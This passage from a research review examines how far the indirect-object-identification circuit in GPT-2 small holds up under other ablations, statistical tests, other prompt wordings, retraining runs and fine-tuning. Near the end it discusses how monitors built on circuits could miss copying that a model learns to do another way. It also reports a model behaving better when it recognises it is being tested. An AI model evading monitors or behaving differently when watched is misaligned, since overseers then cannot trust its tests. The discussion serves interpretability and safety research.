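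The objection is right about erasure. To the extent that copy suppression cancels what the name movers add, their direct effect overstates their contribution, and the smaller drop in performance from removing them is the better measure. The objection also holds against any claim that performance requires these particular heads, because deleting them would do very little to stop the model from completing IOI sentences.

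It is less convincing about the backups. Knowing that Billy was ready to throw doesn't make Suzy's throw a worse explanation of the broken glass, and an account of how the model produces "Mary" has to include the heads that actually copy it. When the question is what performance requires, it is better to treat all the heads that can move names as a group. The extra damage from removing the name movers and their backups together suggests that the model depends much more on the group than on any single head.

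Self-repair makes it easier to miss such heads when searching for circuits. Rushing and Nanda think the risk is limited because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. Components near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit could easily be misclassified.

Removing the name movers may also impair abilities that the IOI task doesn't test. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) estimated from GPT-2 small's weights what each head can do, and found that the name movers carry out many operations besides copying names. A backup head that can supply "Mary" will not necessarily perform those other operations.

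## Retesting the indirect-object circuit with other methods and prompts

Wang and colleagues' best-known result is that their 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, measured with one kind of ablation on one family of prompts. Other researchers have since repeated the test with different ablations, statistics and wordings, often with less favourable results. Whether these results undermine a claim about the circuit depends on how strong the claim is. The weakest claim is that the heads affect the model's answer. A stronger one is that these heads and their connections are *the* circuit for the task, and the strongest is that the circuit explains how the model identifies indirect objects in general.

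### How the 87% moves

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed how they measured it.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower (not significantly so for single connections) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
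| Use more reference prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Use prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, acting at particular token positions. But they tested it by ablating whole heads, so each head in the circuit could still read from every other head in it, including those their description doesn't connect it to. Ablating single connections at the specified positions matches their claim more closely. In that test, the circuit's median score is well over 100%, meaning that it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Some of the connections it leaves out presumably lower the right name's score.

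Suppose, for example, that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 89% of the model's, but its scores on the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the model barely prefers one name, a small absolute error becomes a huge percentage, and a few prompts in the real data scored tens of thousands of per cent.

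Those outliers come mostly from dividing by a small number, but the variation among ordinary prompts was also large. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. So the circuit can match the model on average while doing much better than it on some prompts and much worse on others.

This casts little doubt on the heads' effects. The best evidence for those effects comes from experiments such as reversing the S-inhibition heads' signal, which made the model prefer the wrong name, and that evidence doesn't depend on the faithfulness score. But the 87% score can't be read as the share of the task the circuit explains. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who had started with a different test might also have included different connections in the circuit.

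### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler generated its weights from a program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y x z x", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

One connection runs from the input directly to an attention head in the second layer, which uses it only to get the position of each token. These positions are the same for every string. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones from another string, which changes nothing, so the connection is excluded when resampling is used instead.

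Differences between ablation methods had already caused confusion. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three search methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to search for single connections and tested them against the circuit needed under resampling. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

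The ablation method determines whether deciding to output a name counts as part of the IOI task. It doesn't count under Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, which keeps the information that a name comes next. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model expect a name.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the right name was the model's most likely continuation. The model was right 79.7% of the time. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 7.5% of prompts with other objects. Across five random sets of prompts, it failed on 75–93% of the prompts about keys.

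Wang and colleagues' 99.3% figure comes from comparing only the two names, so the results need not conflict. After "gave the keys to", the model may predict "the", as in "the car" or "the house". If so, explaining how it chooses between Mary and John would not explain most of these failures.

### Choosing the replacement that does the least damage

Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance, is a partial solution. Li and Janson applied it to everything outside a circuit at once and measured how much the output probabilities differed from the full model's.

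They then searched for circuits that outperformed the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Using mean ablation, resampling, or replacements from matched prompts with other names, they found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less error. The hand-found circuit looks very poor under these methods, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error.

A likely reason is that the search can select components that carry no information about the names, because replacing them would disrupt later layers and increase the error. Optimal ablation avoids much of this disruption. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit found with it had 62% less error than the best found with mean ablation and 88% less than the best found with resampling.

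So the hand-found circuit includes more of the relevant information than the other tests suggest. But the method is generous, because Li and Janson fit the constants to make the ablated model match the full one. The constants can produce effects that are the same on every prompt, such as raising the scores of names in general, but they can't carry information about which name is right on a particular prompt. Optimal ablation is therefore a good test of where the information that distinguishes Mary from John travels. It doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since the search still found a better one of the same size, or that the circuit works on other kinds of sentence, for which the constants might be unsuitable.

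### Statistical tests of the two circuits

Faithfulness scores also have no natural threshold for success. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. The paper tested the IOI circuit, three other circuits from trained models and two from compiled models. One of those three was an induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only transformer.

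| Test | What the circuit has to do | Induction circuit | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outperform the full model on about half the prompts (40–60%) | Fails (3%) | Fails (24%) |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with a performance unrelated to the full model's when ablated | Passes | Fails |
| Minimality | Contain no unnecessary connections | Passes | Fails |

Both circuits from compiled models passed all three tests, as they should.

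Shi and colleagues tested minimality by comparing the circuit's connections with random ones. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new connections each time and recorded how much the score changed. Roughly, a real connection counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a larger effect than removing most of the random ones. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. The circuit therefore includes unnecessary connections, and the search in Wang and colleagues' own completeness test showed that it also leaves things out.

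Equivalence is a very strict requirement. If a circuit's logit difference were 3.5 on every prompt and the model's were 3.56, the circuit would never outperform the model, so it would fail as badly as a circuit that did nothing. The failure of both circuits shows that they are consistently worse than the model under this ablation, but not how much worse.

The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes if the test can't detect a relationship, which is more likely with little data, and the induction dataset had only 40 passages. The measured strength of the relationship was 0.001 for both circuits, to three decimal places, but it was statistically significant only for the IOI circuit. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a real relationship. The induction circuit also comes from a very small model, so its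 results don't apply to the induction heads of a model like Llama-3-8B.

Shi and colleagues then used a more lenient standard, comparing each circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size. The circuit is therefore not an arbitrary part of the network that happened to score well, whatever its faults as a complete description.

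Oddly, with resampling, ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This is possible because replacing every activation gives the model's normal response to another prompt, while replacing only some gives later layers a mixture of activations from two prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that damage from ablation is poor evidence by itself that someone has found the right circuit.

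### Looking for the worst prompts

To find out where the IOI circuit fails most, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the first prompt and took all other activations from the second. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the model's, which is 0 if the two are identical. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case, more than five standard deviations above the average.

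In the worst case, the prompt has Tiffany and Sean go to a house, where Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model strongly predicted "Tiffany". The circuit's top predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", in that order. Daniel appears only in the replacement prompt, where Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" would be a sensible continuation there. The circuit's output seems to come partly from the replacement prompt, so the circuit failed to keep out that prompt's information as much as it failed to choose between Tiffany and Sean.

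Six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This is plausible, but the other four cases involve a basketball. Across the ten cases, the correct name is typically a woman's and the names in the replacement prompt are typically men's, so conflicting information about gender may also contribute.

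The size of the divergence is hard to interpret. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit still ranked the right name first, and the published logits for the final word imply a divergence much smaller than the 13 or more that the paper reports. The replacement prompts differed from the originals in place and object as well as names, which makes the test harsher than usual. However, a circuit for completing phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" did much better under similar treatment. Its worst divergence was 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

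The test therefore shows that the IOI circuit isn't enough to reproduce the model's full output, even on ordinary sentences from the original task. It is less informative about the narrower claim that the circuit selects between the two names, because the divergence also includes changes in the probability of other words, such as "them".

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passed all these tests might have rivals that passed them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including:

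```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Researchers who find a circuit that computes XOR would like to know how it does so. In a single network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

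They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so even this strict causal test could not narrow the candidates to one.

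The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least for up to four operations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

The totals overstate the practical problem. Many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, and requiring right answers on such a simple function rules out few circuits. Language models also have to use each component for far more than these networks do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not apply to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. They also point out that finding a unique circuit may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a model.

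Finding more than one faithful circuit doesn't imply that their components are by-products. In the earlier example where either A or B can produce the answer alone, each is a faithful circuit, and both affect the output. But it is doubtful whether either should be called "the circuit" when the other is also faithful.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem in real language models. They tested the kind of copying that induction heads do, where the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a control condition with tokens drawn according to their frequency. They ran an automated circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

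The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but the differences seem to come from the search, which picks among connections that can replace one another. They therefore don't show that the models copy rare words in a different way. Connections that the search had found for only one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits that worked equally well.

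The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

In this case, several circuits are different samples of a single mechanism. This supports the claim that the models have a definite way of copying, but it also weakens the case for treating any one list of connections as the explanation. A connection that appears in only one search may be a by-product of that search, even if the mechanism isn't a by-product of training.

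Bayat Makou and colleagues give another reason to be careful with the lists. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just those the search selected, and this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But for the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that testing single connections gave the higher score. The two results are compatible because restoring extra connections can bring back helpful and harmful contributions, and the balance depends on the task and the measure.

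### The same task in other words

If circuits differ only because the search is noisy, a circuit found on one wording of a task should also work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this for IOI. They changed the order of the names, put the second clause in the passive, added a third person or a filler sentence, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". For each wording, they used an automated method to select the 5% of the model's connections that seemed to matter most, then scored the resulting circuit on that wording and on related ones.

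| Model | Pairs of wordings where both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In GPT-2 small, no two circuits both worked on each other's prompts. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared and found that their circuits transferred broadly. Circuits with different connections may or may not be interchangeable, and the only way to find out is to test each one on the other's prompts.

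A circuit for a harder wording may contain everything that an easier one needs and more, so the mostly one-way transfer doesn't imply that each wording has its own mechanism. Some of the failures may also be small, because a transfer counts as a failure whenever the loss in faithfulness exceeds chance variation between test prompts. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers, four of them for IOI, are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms in the four tasks that Rai and colleagues studied.

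Some of the wordings also change the task. GPT-2 small is right at least 98.8% of the time on the two standard name orders, but only 68.4% with a filler sentence and 60.8% with three people. In the passive version, "John was given a drink by", the right answer is the giver, not the indirect object. A model that outputs the name that appears once would get this right, but it might not use the same circuit.

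Rai and colleagues also show why a high faithfulness score on a mixed set of prompts can be misleading. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of additions and questions about which object is in a box. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 would match the full model. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The circuit from the mixture had combined parts of two mechanisms, which its scores did not reveal. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates are much more alike than these two tasks, but the 26 heads in their circuit could similarly include some that matter only for certain templates.

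Rai and colleagues found their circuits automatically, so these results do not test the 26 heads themselves. Still, together with the isolated circuit's surprising success on sentences that repeat both names, they leave little support for the claim that the published circuit covers the task in general. It is also hard to defend the claim that this is the only correct circuit, since removing a fifth of its connections has little effect and some other circuits of the same size do better. None of this undermines the claim that its heads affect the choice between two names on the original templates.

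Reversing the S-inhibition heads' signal separately for each wording would test the circuit's scope more directly. If this switched the model's preference to the wrong name for every wording, the model would be using the same heads for all of them, even if the automated searches selected different connections around those heads.

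## Whether the same circuits appear across training runs, sizes and fine-tuning

Most of the evidence about the IOI circuit comes from one training run of one model, GPT-2 small. If name mover heads appeared in every model that can do the task and in none that can't, they would seem much less likely to be an accident of that run. If the ability also improved as the heads grew stronger, that would suggest the heads contribute to it.

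A regular side effect of training would also recur across models. A car engine gets hot whenever it runs, and hotter when it works harder, but the heat doesn't turn the wheels. Models with similar designs and training text will probably share side effects as well as working parts, so recurrence is evidence against coincidence but not against a by-product. A failure to recur doesn't show that a circuit is a by-product either, because two models can do the same task with different heads and each can depend on its own.

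It is more informative to repeat the interventions in each model, or to look for cases where the structure and the ability come apart.

### When the heads appear

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, they ran an automated search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks, including IOI.

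Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every size that learned the task, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Larger models did not always learn sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-weight models learned at about the pace of the 160-million-weight model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time these heads take to form may limit how fast any model can learn the task. This is plausible, but they did not search for circuits in the two largest models, whose slower learning most needs explaining.

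As with Olsson and colleagues' induction heads, the timing could have another cause, especially since all the Pythia models trained on the same dataset.

### Different heads, similar procedure

Individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, with no lasting fall in the model's IOI performance. Another head, which promoted the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in a later layer was gaining it.

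To find out whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues repeated the path patching at many checkpoints. For each of the circuit's three main steps, they calculated roughly this:

```
share = effect of the heads with the expected role
        / effect of all heads that could act at this step
```

For example, if the S-inhibition heads account for 1.5 out of a total effect of 2 on the name movers, their share is 75%. The shares stayed fairly level after the circuit formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

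This is much better evidence than recurrence alone, because the researchers tested the heads' effects again each time. Heads that contributed nothing could not account for most of the effect on the answer. But the test allows a lot of variation, because the researchers reclassified the heads at every checkpoint, and a name mover only had to score above 10% on a copying test. Where the share is 50%, heads with no known role account for the other half of the effect at that step.

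The 160-million-weight model did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads hinder GPT-2 small on the task by lowering the right name's score, but they help the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score. Both names are already strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the one that occurs more often.

Wang and colleagues had found only a partial match in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again affected the answer directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding, since their test also allows for heads that don't fit the known roles.

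### Training the same model again

Models that differ only in their random seeds provide a cleaner comparison than models of different sizes. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of the 160-million-weight Pythia model. They paired IOI prompts that repeat different names, such as one where John gives the drink and one where Mary does. While the model ran on one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those from the other prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They called a set of heads sufficient if swapping its outputs succeeded on more than 90% of pairs.

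All ten models were 91–99% accurate on the task. The smallest sufficient set of heads had one head in two models, two heads in four models and three heads in three models. In the tenth model, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. The best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run but only 23.6% in another.

The number of heads needed also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five.

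Some of these changes in number reflect only small changes in the model, because a head counts as sufficient if it succeeds on 91% of pairs but not if it succeeds on 89%. The fall from 93% to 29% is too large to explain this way. The answer had spread over more heads, while the model's performance on the task barely changed.

Exchanging the heads' outputs changes the answer, so these results don't suggest that the heads are by-products. They show that the ability doesn't require a particular number of heads. The runs could still use the same procedure, because five heads could jointly do what one head does elsewhere. Name movers and S-inhibition heads both act at the last token, so the count alone doesn't identify which kind the answer depended on.

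Copying was spread across more heads in every run. On an induction task, the search found no set of fewer than twelve heads that was sufficient, which fits the evidence that removing one induction head often has little effect.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without using any particular task. They trained 26 small model designs repeatedly, most of them 50 times, and matched each head to the head with the most similar attention in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 (identical) in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match.

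Training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made the heads in deeper models considerably more alike across runs but barely changed the quality of the models' predictions. How reliably a head recurs therefore depends partly on training choices that hardly affect performance, so recurrence is a poor measure of how much a head matters. However, Bali and colleagues compared only where heads attend, so two heads that they matched could still write different information.

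### What different models share

The information that models use may vary less across models than the heads that carry it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searched three sizes of GPT-2 and one model each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families for a small set of directions in the residual stream that controls the choice of name. Intervening on these directions reversed the choice in all six. Removing them reduced performance to near chance, while removing random directions had no effect.

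To see whether the models represent the prompts alike, the researchers removed the variation due to the task and the sentence templates. In what remained, the leading correlation between models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when they shuffled the prompts. So the similarity is not due only to every model having to represent which name is right. The models could still compute the same information with different heads, so this is evidence for a shared intermediate result rather than a shared circuit.

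Components can also recur without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran automated searches on IOI and five other tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, selecting the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each prompt. With their main search method, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a prompt were also selected for at least half of the other prompts in the task.

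Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuit for a different task. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which most tasks seem to need. On a logic task, the components recurred just as reliably, but removing them hurt performance only slightly more than removing random ones.

Some of the recurrence may come from the search method. One method found circuits for two different tasks that shared 56% of their components. A second method's circuits shared only 23% of their components with the first method's circuits for the same task. Tigges and colleagues searched with a version of the first method, so their path patching is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap between their automatically found circuits.

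### Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers

If the heads produce the behaviour, training that changes the behaviour should also change what the heads do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small (training the finished model further) on correct IOI sentences and on three kinds of corrupted ones. Two of the three kinds noticeably changed the circuit.

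| Ending after "John gave a drink to" | Change in behaviour | Change in the heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (correct) | Logit difference rises from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes through the data | Name movers attend less to "John"; a backup head becomes a name mover |
| An unrelated name | "Mary" scores barely higher than other names after three passes | Name movers stop copying "Mary"; S-inhibition heads steer attention away from both names |
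| "John" | Logit difference falls to −11.06 after five passes | Name movers promote "John"; S-inhibition heads have almost no effect |

Further training on correct sentences strengthened the existing circuit and added heads that performed the same functions. After 100 passes, the model's logit difference reached 26.83. The original circuit's heads then scored only about 0.4 less than the enlarged circuit, so they still accounted for nearly all of its performance.

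Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences restored their performance and returned the heads to their original roles. Performance and the heads' roles therefore changed together during both corruption and retraining.

In the same experiment, copying attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original model, one head at a time, had the largest effects for heads in the circuit. This supports the view that changes in these heads caused the change in behaviour rather than accompanying it.

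Training on correct sentences also strengthened the negative name movers, even though they lower the right name's score. Without interventions, anyone who saw these heads and the ability grow together would have concluded that the heads help. The likely explanation is copy suppression, in which the negative heads have more to suppress when the name movers promote "Mary" more strongly. This also fits the model trained to answer "John", where the negative heads came to suppress "John" instead.

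Fine-tuning GPT-2 small does not show whether a model needs the indirect-object-identification circuit to learn the task. The model already had the circuit, and adjusting heads that affect the answer is probably easier than building a different mechanism. A stronger test would be to block these heads throughout fine-tuning and check whether the model learns the task in another way.

### Predicting behaviour from heads that don't cause it

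Li and colleagues provide the clearest case of a structure that accompanies a behaviour without supporting it. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules classified every training string the same way. The first accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to nest properly. All the models learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy. They were then tested on strings such as "())(()", which the first rule accepts and the second rejects.

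In this string, the third bracket has no opening bracket to match. Some heads paid more or less attention to such brackets than to the others. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking nesting if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They looked for these heads using only strings on which the two rules agree.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

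A model's depth and training settings also help predict its rule, so the researchers compared them with the heads as predictors on held-out models. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a model that followed the nesting rule above one that did not, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The heads scored 0.85 and the settings 0.95. When the held-out models had a combination of settings absent from the predictor's training data, the heads still scored 0.73 while the settings fell to 0.54, so the heads provide some information about a model that its settings do not.

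Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that attended to the violations followed the nesting rule less often after this change, as expected if those heads supported the rule. Other heads attended to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise attended to the remaining brackets. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after the change, although both kinds predicted the rule about equally well. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern.

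A head can be informative in this way if it shares a cause with the behaviour. A model that learns to nest brackets must track depth somewhere, and this information may shape the attention of a head that contributes nothing useful to the model's answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful heads either are side effects of learning the rule or malfunction on the new strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because training that shrinks unnecessary weights made them more common.

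The results were weaker for 79 somewhat larger models that turn English statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model should move the main clause's "does" rather than the earlier "doesn't". Fifty-nine models had an early head that attended to the main clause's verb in ordinary sentences. Going by the published rates, about 45 of them mostly preferred the right verb in the harder sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head. Ablating the heads changed performance by less than one percentage point.

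These are good examples of what the by-product argument predicts, but Li et al. selected the heads by where they attend. Tigges et al. and He et al. tested the heads' effects on the answer, and a head that only accompanies the right answer would be much less likely to pass those tests.

In the bracket models, spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models whose answers on the new strings changed a great deal. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model may compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, so an ablation that does little harm on standard prompts is weak evidence that the model never relies on the head.

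## What a negative answer would mean for circuit-based interpretability

The damage from a negative answer depends on what people want the circuit for. In the bracket models, some heads predicted which rule a model would follow without contributing to that behaviour. This wouldn't matter much to someone who only wants to predict the behaviour, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to change it.

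### Four negative answers and five uses

Researchers hope to use circuits to explain a model's outputs, predict its behaviour on new inputs, edit it, monitor it, and argue that it is safe. Suppose a company's chatbot has a document in its prompt that it must keep confidential. Engineers might use the chatbot's induction heads to explain a past leak, predict which requests will cause another, remove the ability to leak, raise an alarm when copying begins, or argue that a leak can't happen.

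| What turns out to be true | Explain | Predict | Edit | Monitor | Argue for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not use the circuit | Fails | Works while a correlation lasts | Fails | Works while a correlation lasts | Fails |
| Other parts can replace it | Works | Works for the intact model | Weakened | Misses other active routes | Weakened |
| The model could have learned without it | Works | Works for this model | May not survive retraining | May not survive retraining | Covers only this model |
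| It matters only for a few kinds of prompt | Works for those prompts | Works for those prompts | Misses other prompts | Misses other prompts | Covers only those prompts |

Only the first answer, that the heads contributed nothing to a leak, would make an explanation of the leak that cites them false. The heads' activity might still predict leaks, because something else could cause both. But editing the heads would not prevent leaks, and it might damage the model in other ways if later parts of the model had adapted to them.

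If the heads are in use but replaceable, they still explain the leak, just as Suzy's rock explains the broken bottle even though Billy was ready to throw. Preventing the leak by editing the model is harder. Llama-2-7B could still paraphrase a sentence after Feucht and colleagues ablated many of its induction heads, so ablating the chatbot's heads might stop it from repeating a random password but not from revealing what the document means. To argue that the chatbot can't leak, the engineers would have to rule out every other route, including any that matter only after the usual one is removed.

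The replaceability of induction heads is less of a problem for monitoring, because a monitor leaves the heads in place. A monitor that detects copying by watching these heads works as long as the model normally copies through them. It could stop working if the developer also trained the model not to trigger it. When Şahin and colleagues penalised prefix-matching attention, their model still learned to copy, but in a way that a monitor based on prefix matching would miss.

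That experiment also shows that if a circuit was not needed for learning, explanations of the finished model are unaffected, but preventing the circuit from forming may not prevent the model from learning the ability. Engineers would have to repeat their tests on the next version of the chatbot, which might copy in another way.

A circuit that matters only for some prompts can still explain the model's outputs on those prompts. But an edit based on it may miss other wordings of the same request, and it may damage unrelated tasks that use the same heads. Li and Subramani found that building circuits from smaller parts solves only the problem of damage to other tasks. With circuits of MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. This difference almost disappeared with circuits of whole heads and MLPs. But the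 neurons that recurred in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt, and ablating them did not change accuracy on IOI.

Addition was an exception. Ablating the heads and MLPs found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. Circuits can therefore sometimes guide a fairly targeted edit, but someone has to measure the side effects each time.

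### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many disputes of this kind arise because researchers make a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** Some activations differ between refusals and other answers. This shows that a researcher can read refusal from them, but not that they produce it.
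- **Intervention:** Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that these activations are the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.
- **Counterfactual:** On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse. This explains a single case and does not automatically extend to others.

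A review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The researchers inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely, so the result measures how the claims were worded rather than whether they were wrong.

By this standard, the patching experiments on GPT-2 small support the claim that the IOI heads affect the choice of name, but not that those heads are *the* circuit, since other circuits of the same size can do better. Joshi and colleagues add that showing that a component is necessary requires counterfactual evidence about particular prompts.

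Counterfactual evidence may be easier to get from a neural network than from most systems, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with a head ablated. Most events can't be rerun with one cause removed. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, a problem Joshi and colleagues also raise. An engineer deciding whether to delete the name mover heads needs to know how much performance drops when the backup heads can respond. For explaining the intact model's answer, it is more useful to measure the drop with the backup heads prevented from responding.

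An account that is detailed enough for steering may also be too coarse for editing. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, may require only finding the group of dimensions that carries a concept. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating it from its neighbours.

### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Other researchers want to judge interpretability mainly by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress" and lists self-repair among the obstacles. It now recommends choosing a proxy task, which is a measurable problem in current models, to track progress towards a larger goal.

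The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know which circuit the model used to recognise a test.

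On this view, a negative answer about a circuit matters only if it makes some useful task fail. The IOI work still has some value because it produced a falsifiable prediction, which Google DeepMind accepts as a proxy task. The prediction was that a second mention of the right name would make GPT-2 small more likely to choose the wrong one. But the team wants such predictions to serve a larger goal, and it holds studies of tiny models like GPT-2 small to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to current models.

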